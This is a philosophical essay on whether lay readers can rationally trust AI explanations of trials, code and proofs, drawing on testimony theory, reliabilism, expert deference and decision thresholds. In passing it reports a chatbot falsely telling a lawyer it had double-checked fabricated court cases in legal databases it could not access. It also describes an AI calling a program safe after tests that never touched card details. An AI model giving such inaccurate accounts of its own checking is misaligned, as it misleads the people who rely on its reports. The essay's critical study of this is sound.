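# When non-experts can rationally trust AI explanations of work they cannot check

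## What a reader relies on when an AI explains technical work

People who cannot judge a clinical trial, a computer program or a mathematical proof have always relied on someone else to explain it. Many now ask an AI system, usually a large language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. It answers immediately, at whatever level the reader asks for. Whether the reader has good grounds to believe the answer is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It is also a factual question about how often such answers are right and whether readers notice when they are wrong.

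The reader is a non-expert who can follow an explanation in outline but cannot check for themselves whether the work behind it is right. "The work" means the study, code, proof or analysis being explained, whether people or an AI produced it.

Here are three examples of such readers. A patient whose doctor has offered her a new drug pastes the drug's trial report into a chatbot and reads the summary. A founder who cannot code has had an AI build a booking system that stores customers' card details. He asks the AI whether the program is safe to launch, and the answer is yes. A schoolteacher who likes mathematics reads an AI's account of a newly announced two-hundred-page proof in a field she never studied, and her only stake is whether she ends up with a true opinion.

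### Three links between the work and the reader

The patient needs three things to reach a true belief from the summary. The trial's conclusion must be right (correctness), the summary must match the trial report, including its limits and degree of certainty (fidelity), and the patient must read the summary accurately. If the investigators botched the randomisation, even a careful summary won't help her. If they tested the drug only on adults under 65 and the summary omits the age limit, the summary lacks fidelity. If the summary includes the limit but the patient, who is 78, skims past it, the error is in her reading.

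The links are harder to separate in the founder's case, because one AI produced both the program and the assurance that it was safe, but each link can still fail. The program may leak card details. The AI may have run a dozen tests, none of which involved card details, and so had too little evidence to call the program safe. Or it may have said "safe against the common attacks I tested for", and the founder took in only the word "safe".

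Suppose the trial has a 95% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the summary has a 90% chance of being faithful, and if both hold, the patient has a 90% chance of reading the summary correctly. Although each step is likely to succeed, the chance that all three do is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77, which leaves a nearly one in four chance that at least one fails.

Each figure in the multiplication has to be conditional on the earlier links holding. If the trials that are hardest to get right are also the hardest to summarise, failures will cluster, and multiplying separately measured averages will understate the chance that every link holds. The patient might also misread a bad summary and reach the truth by luck, so 0.77 is not exactly her chance of ending up with a true belief, though she can't rely on such luck.

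George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in 1699, calculates how a story loses credibility as it passes from one person to the next. If each reporter provides five sixths of full certainty, the story's credibility is 25/36 after two reporters and 125/216, or about 58%, after three. If each provides 100/106, or about 94%, it falls to about 50% after twelve. Hooper rated reporters by their integrity and their ability, which he divided into understanding what they heard and remembering it until they passed it on.

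He also pointed out that a whole narrative is less secure than any single item in it. If six equally notable particulars have a five-sixths chance of all being right, the odds that any one of them is right are 35 to 1. So a reader who needs one fact from a long summary can be surer of that fact than of the whole summary, as long as errors fall on the items at random. If errors tend to fall on the conclusion, which is usually the one item the reader came for, the reader loses that extra assurance.

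### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean forming a belief by being told something, whether by a friend reporting a sports result or a witness in court. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful", and observes that nearly everyone in the field accepts testimony as a major source of knowledge. Philosophers disagree about how and when it works. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes the dispute as being over whether beliefs based on testimony are presumptively justified.

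*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines reductionism as the view that, to trust testimony, a hearer needs positive reasons to think it reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no standing reason to think the claim false. The view is called reductionism because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. For example, I hear you say something, remember that you are usually right, and infer that it is true. Some reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general. Others require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which are easier to supply because anyone can check, for instance, whether a friend has a new puppy.

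Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it. Their opponents object that this permits gullibility, because it would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counts against the claim. Anti-reductionists respond that a three-year-old surely learns from her parents without evidence of their track record, and that a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions in a strange city seems entitled to believe the answer. Some psychological evidence also suggests that people are bad at spotting false testimony, which makes it doubtful that their trust rests on skilled monitoring. Hybrid views divide the burden between hearer and speaker. In one, the hearer needs only enough reason to make reliance not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable.

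It is unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot. One argument for trusting speakers by default, from Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, is that people naturally tend to tell the truth, believe what they hear, and have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. If a language model tends to produce true sentences, that tendency comes from training, and readers learned to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy by dealing with people. An anti-reductionist could consistently trust strangers by default but not software.

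Whether an AI system testifies at all is also open to dispute. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat such systems as informants, whose claims they take up and reason with, rather than as instruments such as thermometers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it, because it has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. On either account, the reader is in the position of a hearer who has a claim but no evidence of their own for it.

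Whether people have a default right to believe what they are told matters less in practice than the long debate about it suggests. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. Believing the speaker seems reasonable until the listener opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He then loses whatever right he had to believe the speaker, wherever that right came from. Readers of AI explanations are in a similar but less extreme position, because they know that these systems are often right and that a wrong answer can be just as fluent. They therefore need reasons that bear on the particular answer they are reading.

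### Experts whom one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, gives the best-known argument that a careful reader need not study the work behind a claim. Hardwig considered a layperson who has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. He argued that this person can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and that this is enough to make the belief rational. He used himself as an example. After a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

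Hardwig argues that beliefs borrowed from others are more rational than the crude, untested and badly informed beliefs people would end up with if they insisted on thinking everything through alone. Calling borrowed belief irrational would also imply, absurdly, that people become less rational as their society learns more, since each person holds a smaller share of the evidence. Scientists also depend on borrowed beliefs. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Data collection alone took about 50 person-years, and no single university could have done the experiment.

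From this he concluded that a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to them. The layperson may raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they are any good. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, presents the same point as a tension between intellectual independence and the love of truth, because thinking for oneself is typically not the best available way to reach an answer. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, largely concedes that thinking for oneself does not benefit the thinker, but defends it in some cases because it benefits other people.

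Hardwig allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the outcome, lying, or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument and will find the bias. He also granted that laypeople cannot rationally defer when they have no way of telling who the experts are.

When applied to AI, the argument depends on a condition he mentioned only briefly, that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. The patient's chain ends with the investigators whose data the summary is based on, but the founder's may not end with anyone who has evidence. If neither the AI nor anyone else has examined how the program stores card details, no one has good reasons for the founder to borrow, however humbly he defers.

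Goldman accepted much of this but disliked a word that Hardwig used, "blind". If trust in experts were blind, it is hard to see how it could be justified. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a claim and still have reasons of another kind, for thinking that this expert is more likely to be right than that one. The problem is sharpest when two experts disagree. A default right to believe speakers is no help then, because the novice cannot believe both. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

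- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
- agreement from other experts on one side or the other;
- appraisals by people who are placed to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the expert's past record.

Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best of these kinds of evidence. A novice may later be able to check a claim that she can't check today. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether there is one. Evidence about interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cited a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, by Friedberg and colleagues (1999), in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding.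 The patient would do well to check the trial report for who funded it before she worries about the chatbot.

Thomas Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, is more sceptical about the list. He thinks that quacks can argue as smoothly as real experts and that laypeople can check track records only in some fields, chiefly those that make predictions. He relies instead on trust in science as an institution that selects competent people, and on agreement among those people. Neither scheme fits an AI system well. No profession has certified its training, and a second system that agrees with it may have learned from much the same text. It does have a track record, which is long in some areas.

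### What "rational" means here

Relying on an AI explanation can be rational and still lead to error. In *Rational decision making in medicine*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017) argue that a doctor's rational decision can turn out wrong, and that it is rational because it takes the consequences of possible errors into account. They also distinguish epistemic rationality, which concerns getting at the truth, from the kind that concerns reaching one's goals. A reader of AI explanations needs both kinds. The reader should believe an explanation as strongly as their reasons support, and decide how to act based on the strength of that belief and what is at stake.

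The second part has a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right, *G* what the reader gains by relying on it if it is right, and *L* what the reader loses by relying on it if it is wrong, both measured against not relying on it at all. The expected value of relying is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If the loss is as large as the gain, *p* must exceed 50%, and if the loss is 19 times the gain, 95%.

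Pauker and Kassirer worked out this threshold for physicians who must decide whether to treat before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same expression as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treatment and *H* is the net harm. By one estimate, the benefit of treating suspected tuberculosis is about 36 times the harm, so treatment makes sense once the probability of disease passes 1/37, which is under 3%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the opposite case, a suspicious lung lesion, where doctors want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

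The chain from the trial to the patient has a 77% chance of holding, so relying on it is justified only where the loss from a mistake is less than about 3.3 times the gain from being right. That is enough for deciding whether to raise the drug at her next appointment, where a mistake would waste a few minutes. For the founder, launching this week rather than next might bring in a little revenue, while a leak of card details might put the company out of business. If his possible loss is 19 times his gain, the same 77% chance of being right is far too low, because he would need more than 95%, and each of three equally strong links would have to hold more than 98% of the time.

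The formula assumes that no more information is available, but the founder can pay a security engineer for two days' work, which is probably better than either launching or giving up. People also differ in how heavily they weigh a harm against a missed benefit, and the 2018 paper adds a term for this. A founder who minds the leak twice as much as the bare figures suggest needs *p* to be at least 97.4% instead of 95%. The greatest difficulty is estimating *p*, which the formula takes as given. A reader who overestimates it can sincerely believe it meets the threshold when it doesn't.

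### Believing, acting and understanding

Whether to believe a claim and whether to act on it are separate questions. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria because there is a modest chance of it, without believing the patient has the disease. The founder may believe with 90% confidence that his program is safe and still be right not to launch it. The teacher has no decision to make, so she only needs to work out how confident to be.

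Having true beliefs about a subject is different from understanding it. Grundmann describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. The friend answers all his questions correctly and at once, so Max's mathematical beliefs are almost all true, but he cannot do any of the mathematics. Grundmann holds that being told why something is so does not by itself give a person understanding of it, though a good teacher can help by pointing to the right features. Hardwig had gone further and asked whether he could know, on a physicist's authority, that a quark is a fundamental particle when he had no notion of what a quark is. He left readers to choose whether people can know things they do not understand or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any one member.

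Unlike the physicist's bare assertion, an AI explanation gives reasons in words the reader can follow, which makes it both attractive and hazardous. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for what happens when plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so that a user feels they have an answer without having judged it. The teacher may close the chat feeling that she sees why the theorem is true, but she might feel exactly the same after reading a clear account of a proof with a gap on page 140.

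### Three views of what trust rests on

On one view, a reader may believe a source that has been right often enough on similar questions. Some defenders of this view add that the source's verdict should replace the reader's own reasons altogether, which philosophers call preemption. On a second view, a person or institution must answer for the claim and have something to lose if it is false. On a third, readers should trust only what they can test, either in the work itself or, failing that, in the arguments for it or its consequences. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. How often do AI explanations distort the work? Can lay readers tell a right explanation from a wrong one? Does a good record on questions people can check predict reliability on questions they cannot? How much assurance does a machine-checked proof give someone who cannot read it? Does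 a second AI, assigned to agree or to object, add anything that the first did not?

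## The view that a good record is enough

The simplest view is that a source deserves trust as long as it is right often enough. A patient who believes a summary is equally well informed if it is true, and equally misled if it is false, whether software or a conscientious doctor wrote it. People who hold this view can admit that AI systems differ from human advisers in many ways, but they think a difference matters only if it affects how likely the source is to be right.

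The view is an application of reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Goldman had developed before he turned to the problem of experts. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Eyesight in good light meets this standard, unlike wishful thinking. The theory is externalist, which means that what justifies a belief may lie outside the believer's awareness. A child who sees a cat on the stairs can be justified in believing it is there because her eyesight is reliable, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

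### Results that nobody can check step by step

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. A simulation whose every step is logged would still be opaque if nobody could live long enough to read the log. They think most scientific computing is opaque to human beings and will stay so. If justified belief required surveying every step, scientists would have no right to believe most computed results. Mathematicians similarly cannot test a claim about all the natural numbers one number at a time. They rely on general methods such as induction, which then need to be justified.

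Durán and Formanek name four sources of justification for simulations, and only one is a track record, meaning the history of successes and failures with similar simulations. The second is programmers verifying that the code does what they intended and validating its outputs against measurements. The third is testing whether a result survives changes to the assumptions, and the fourth is the knowledge of the experts who build and use such simulations.

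Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. A team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. To justify the team's belief, Durán looks at how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and at whether a competent research community is ready to reject bad outputs, rather than tracing how the system connected the drug to the proteins that help the virus enter cells. He compares the system to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are doing, and other scientists can dispute what those users report.

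Durán also treats reliability as a propensity, meaning that a reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs across a suitable range of cases, including untried ones. A good record is evidence of that propensity, but it can also come from luck or easy questions.

His most awkward example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán takes to mean it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán says that nobody is justified in believing from a person's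 face that they are a criminal, however accurate the classifier is.

That is hard to reconcile with his own definition, which counts an output as justified if it comes from an algorithm that is right most of the time. A consistent reliabilist has to say either that the network would do badly on new faces, and so was never reliable, or that beliefs based on it are justified after all. The network probably would do badly on new faces. Durán doubts that it would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos, and even if it did, the proportion of criminals would change. Suppose the network correctly labels 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. In a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only about 16% of the people it flags would be criminals.

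Some philosophers think opacity is a problem even in a reliable system. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive evidence for it, while Fan holds that opacity rules out such trust. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, grant that medical AI is often very accurate but argue that its opacity undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. A reliabilist can reply that when the stakes are high, a doctor needs a higher probability that the system is right before acting, and that good evidence of that probability is enough. If opacity hides errors, it weakens the evidence, and a reliabilist already counts that against the system.

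Externalism allows a reader's belief in a chatbot's answer to be justified even if she has no idea that the chatbot is reliable, but she can't base her decision to believe it on reliability she is unaware of. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a system's reliability gives a person defeasible reasons, which later evidence can overturn, to use its outputs in acting and in thinking further. The reader still needs some indication that the system is reliable before she can use those reasons.

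### Can software be an authority?

Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, sources whose better position on a subject gives other people reason to defer to them. Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that whether AI systems qualify depends largely on how one defines an authority. If an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments, an AI system may not qualify. On Hauswald's preferred functional definition, an authority need only be better placed to provide reliable knowledge.

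Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to drop the requirement that an authority have beliefs. But people have also deferred to horoscopes, so treating something as an authority is weak evidence that it is one. Accuracy is better evidence, and Lange points to systems that raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer cases than human experts.

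Authority in this sense is relative to a person. An expert has to meet some absolute standard of knowledge, but an authority only has to be much more reliable than the person who consults it. A chatbot could therefore be an authority on topology for the schoolteacher but not for a topologist. This relative standard is fairly easy to meet. A source that is right 70% of the time about software security is much more reliable than a founder who can only guess, but he would still be foolish to launch on the basis of its answer.

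Part of the dispute is over whether AI resembles a human expert at all. Amber Ross models the use of opaque AI on how laypeople relate to experts, whose reasoning they can't follow either. Boisseau (2026) objects to this kind of analogy in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, arguing that a layperson may find both an expert and an AI system opaque, but that this doesn't make both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau complained that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses.

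Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that Boisseau's objections fail against this narrower claim. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. Duede had argued in 2022 that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot be reduced to trust in either instruments or experts. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI as a measuring instrument that learns and therefore does inferential work that scientists used to do themselves. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, prefers to keep the old concepts unchanged and model AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are.

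For a reliabilist, it matters little whether an AI is classed as an instrument, like a thermometer, or as a speaker, like a doctor, since both have to be right. But the classification does affect what evidence of reliability a reader can expect to find. A technician can calibrate a thermometer against known temperatures and explain why it works. A doctor has a licence, colleagues who would notice repeated blunders, and a reputation to lose, and some philosophers think that trust requires a speaker who is accountable for the claim in this way. A general-purpose chatbot comes with less of either kind of evidence, so readers have to rely more on its record.

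### The argument for replacing one's own reasons

Preemptionists say that once a reader has found an authority, she should replace her own opinion with the authority's verdict. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose thesis about authority inspired Linda Zagzebski's theory of belief. The main argument for preemption is about track records.

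1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you adopt its verdict every time, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you weigh its verdict against your own reasons, either the weighing never changes the answer, in which case you might as well have skipped it, or it sometimes does.
4. Each time it does, you swap the answer of a more reliable source for that of a less reliable one, and over many questions you will be right less often.
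5. So, if you want true beliefs, you should let the authority's verdict replace your reasons.

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on a class of yes/no questions, a novice is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 570 and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 410, and the AI is right on 380 of those, or about 93%. A novice who always defers to the AI gets 950 answers right. If she instead overrules it in a random tenth of their disagreements, she loses 38 right answers and gains 3, so her total falls to 915.

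The result doesn't depend much on whether the novice's and the AI's errors are independent. Even if the novice were right on every question the AI got wrong, they would disagree on 450 questions, and the AI would be right on 400 of them.

The weak point is step 4, which assumes that the novice cannot tell when she is right and the AI is wrong. Her 60% is an average, and it may include a few questions on which she is almost certain to be correct. If a chatbot tells the patient that nothing she takes will interact with the new drug, and she knows she never mentioned her blood thinner, her usual success rate on medical questions is irrelevant because she has information the AI lacked.

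Her opinion also affects how confident she should be, even when it doesn't change which answer she should accept. When she and the AI disagree, the AI's answer has a 93% chance of being right. When they agree, the chance is 570 in 590, or about 97%. If she ignores her own opinion, she has to use 95% in both cases. The difference could change what she does. If an error would lose her 15 times what she stands to gain, she needs a probability above 93.75% to act. When she and the AI disagree, she would then act on its answer if she used 95% but not if she used 93%.

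The 97% figure holds only if she formed her view independently. If she agrees because the AI's explanation persuaded her, she has only one piece of evidence.

### Objections, and Lange's alternative

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI. One is that deference becomes uncritical. No authority has considered everything, but a user who has repeatedly seen a system succeed may assume that its answer already accounts for her own reasons. The patient with the blood thinner could make this mistake. A preemptionist might rightly answer that she has misjudged what information the system had, but following a rule to set her own reasons aside makes that misjudgment harder to notice.

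Another objection is that preemption can trap people in a bad community. A follower who has replaced all her own reasons with a corrupt authority's verdicts has no way left to detect the corruption. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, first because it can shape what users see, and second because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt and offers no reasoning to inspect. The second point fits a program that labels X-rays better than a chatbot, which will give reasons and express uncertainty if asked, though those words may not reflect how likely it is to be right. Keeping one's own reasons is also only a limited protection. If the founder has learned everything he knows about security from the same AI, his own reasons will tend to repeat its mistakes.

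The remaining objection is that people who defer to an AI stop having reasons of their own. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it used, and stops reasoning about the case. The doctor then depends on the system without understanding the diagnosis, and over the years may lose the skill to catch its errors. This is a serious problem for a profession. It matters less for the schoolteacher, who never had reasons of her own about the two-hundred-page proof.

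In place of preemption Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one contributory reason that the user adds to the others. The user withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
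- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these holds, the user defers. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, because they would have to show sustained accuracy, allow continuing checks on their reliability, and give users a way to tell when they have a reason not to defer. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have been through rigorous clinical testing.

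### Whether a non-expert could tell

Missing evidence is the problem a non-expert has the best chance of noticing, at least when the question is about her own life. The patient knows her age, her other medicines and how she reacted to a similar drug, so she can add those facts and ask again, as Lange recommends. The founder knows whether he showed the AI the part of the program that handles refunds. The teacher has nothing to add because she is asking about a field she never studied.

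A novice can easily discover that two sources disagree, but it is much harder for her to know whether they are comparably reliable. If two authorities, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, give opposite answers, the answers cancel out, and a novice who is right 60% of the time on her own still has a 60% chance of being right. Under preemption, she has no verdict to adopt. On the total evidence view, she should go with her own opinion, but at 60% she should act on it only if the loss from being wrong would be less than one and a half times the gain from being right. If one source is much worse than the other, its disagreement should barely change her view, but she may need an expert to tell her which source is worse.

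People can tell whether a question falls outside the validated domain only if someone has stated what that domain is. A hospital can read that a scanner's software was approved for chest X-rays of adults. A chatbot answers questions about contract law, heart drugs and payment security in the same tone, and the founder cannot easily find out which subjects it was tested on. It is also unclear whether success on work that people have checked is good evidence of success on work they haven't.

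Recurring error is the hardest condition for one person to detect, because each user sees only a handful of answers and discovers only some of the mistakes. Suppose the founder checks 20 answers and finds at most one error. A source that is right 95% of the time will do that well in about 74% of such samples, but one that is right 85% of the time will still do so in about 18%. To rule out a reliability of 95% or lower, allowing a 5% chance of being fooled by luck, he would need 59 correct answers in a row. Organisations that collect thousands of checked answers can find patterns that his small sample would not reveal.

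The two views agree more often than their definitions suggest. Lange tells users to defer by default, and a preemptionist can accept most of his exceptions, because an AI that is biased or outside its domain is not an authority on the question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority. A preemptionist who has stopped judging the subject for herself still has to keep judging whether the source is an authority on it.

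Preemption and the total evidence view lead to different advice when the reader has her own reasons about the subject. On the total evidence view, those reasons always bear on how confident she should be, and occasionally they are strong enough to reverse the verdict. Lange's view is better for the patient, who has such reasons and can state them. It has almost no advantage over preemption for the teacher, and it is risky for anyone who overrates their own judgment. A novice who treats every hunch as evidence that the AI overlooked will overrule the AI too often, which is the error the track-record argument is meant to prevent.

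### How a novice can know a record

All of this assumes that the reader knows roughly how reliable the source is. Goldman asked how a novice could know this, since scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing which were correct, and a novice by definition has no confident opinions in the field.

His solution is that people may be unable to tell whether a statement is true at one time but able to at another. He calls a statement esoteric for people in a given position if they cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. A prediction about the 2130 eclipse in Santa Fe was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, when he was writing, but will become exoteric on the day. If the same person keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has some special information or method, without knowing what it is or becoming an astronomer.

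Repairs work the same way. A driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can still see that it starts after the mechanic replaces a part. Goldman stresses that many of these questions have very many possible answers, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain correct ones. Someone guessing at five yes/no questions has a one in 32 chance of getting them all right. If each question has a hundred equally likely answers, the chance is one in ten billion.

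Non-experts can check the results of much of what they ask AI to do. The founder can see whether the booking page loads and whether the confirmation email arrives. But what he most needs to check is whether the program keeps card details safe, and he would learn of a flaw only if someone exploited it. A year without a theft may mean only that no one has tried. If the patient takes the drug and recovers, she can't tell whether she would have recovered without it. The teacher may never be able to check the theorem.

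Goldman thought that a few directly verified experts could vouch for many others, by training or assessing them, so that novices need not check every record. Huang's *Track Records* gives a reason for caution about relying on experts to recognise each other. She simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin, updates her beliefs with some random error, and makes a prediction, and all of them can see how accurate the others' past predictions were. When the scientists also averaged in the opinions of colleagues with the best records, their beliefs became less accurate than when they used only their own tosses, and the community became worse at recognising its most accurate members. Huang attributes this to the scientists settling too early on the opinions of a few people.

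Because the simulation is about scientists who borrow one another's conclusions, it shows how a profession's esteem can become a poor substitute for an accurate record, but not that an outsider goes wrong by consulting such a record. Professional esteem for an AI could become a similarly poor substitute if the professionals who might have caught its errors begin to take their answers from it, because their agreement would then be weaker evidence that it is right.

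The eclipse method works best when someone arranges the test in advance. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became well known through a competition whose organisers compare predictions with structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold2 to argue that scientists can depend on an opaque system without trusting it as they would a colleague, provided its reliability is established and the researchers who tested it are trustworthy. Most readers of AI explanations have, at best, a record that someone else compiled, and they have to decide whether to believe that person.

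## The view that trust needs someone who answers for the claim

Some philosophers think that relying on anyone's word means trusting the person who gave it, just as relying on a record means trusting whoever compiled it. On their view, a hearer may believe a claim because a competent and honest person has made it and will have to answer for it if it is false. An AI system is not such a person, so a reader who wants this kind of assurance has to look to the people and organisations behind the system.

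### What a speaker contributes

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who tells him they come from Vermont. He believes the student, assuming that they know where they come from and aren't lying. Philosophers call these conditions competence and sincerity, and the standard view is that a trustworthy speaker must meet both. Both involve belief, since a speaker can't know something without believing it, and being sincere means saying what she believes. Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so neither condition can apply to them.

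*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) describes the assurance view, on which a speaker guarantees what she says, and the hearer may believe her because of that guarantee, not because of evidence that she is reliable. It also discusses Paul Faulkner's theory, in which the hearer expects the speaker to be honest because the hearer depends on her. Social norms make this expectation reasonable, since people caught lying lose their credibility and much else that comes with it. A doctor who misses a common disease is blameworthy in a way that a faulty speedometer is not.

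In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three requirements in the mainstream theories. A testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be able to betray someone's trust, and machines fail all three. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that resembles testimony, but they did not develop it. Álvarez and Espinosa think the term is inadequate because a language model processes information and has no knowledge to pass on. Freiman now prefers "AI-testimony" for statements that an AI generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that the user experiences much as she would a human's.

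The new term doesn't help the patient decide whether to believe her summary. Under Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if those conditions hold and the statement is true. Taken literally, the definition would make a chatbot's lucky guess a source of knowledge.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario and co-authors, argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities it requires. But a person who uses an AI successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who has spent years working with a scanner's software is a much more plausible example than a patient alone with a chatbot, because the patient can contribute little judgment of her own.

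### Five ways of judging a claim online

Even if a chatbot is not a speaker one can trust, a reader might still judge its claims as she would those from an unknown website. Magnus listed five methods for doing this in earlier work on Wikipedia, and he argues that chatbots undermine each of them.

The first is authority, or believing a source because it is reputable. Magnus says chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning statements made with no concern for whether they are true. He argues that because a language model predicts which words are likely to come next, it has a model of discourse but not of the world the discourse is about. He imagines training one on chess games along with commentary and chatter about chess. It might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of moving.

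Magnus considers a counterexample from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. He replies that their model was trained only on games. In a general chatbot, any such board would be a small part of a model of all discourse, and irrelevant text could disturb it. He also cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting fake court opinions that ChatGPT had generated. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

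Readers also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to pick up a field's language and its content together. A chatbot trained on expert prose can reproduce the language whether or not the content is right.

Readers can reject a chatbot's answer because it is implausible, but plausibility alone isn't enough reason to accept one. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can tell from the thesis's name that this answer is wrong. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that may be reason enough to believe it, but Magnus thinks a chatbot's output doesn't distinguish assertions from guesses.

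Calibration means checking a source on what the reader already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This is sensible with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. It is less reliable with ChatGPT, which could give a pretty good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but often gave terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. Without the earlier discussion of inductive risk, it would say that it had no information about the thesis.

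The last method is sampling, which means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and he asks why a reader who also consults traditional sources would need the chatbot.

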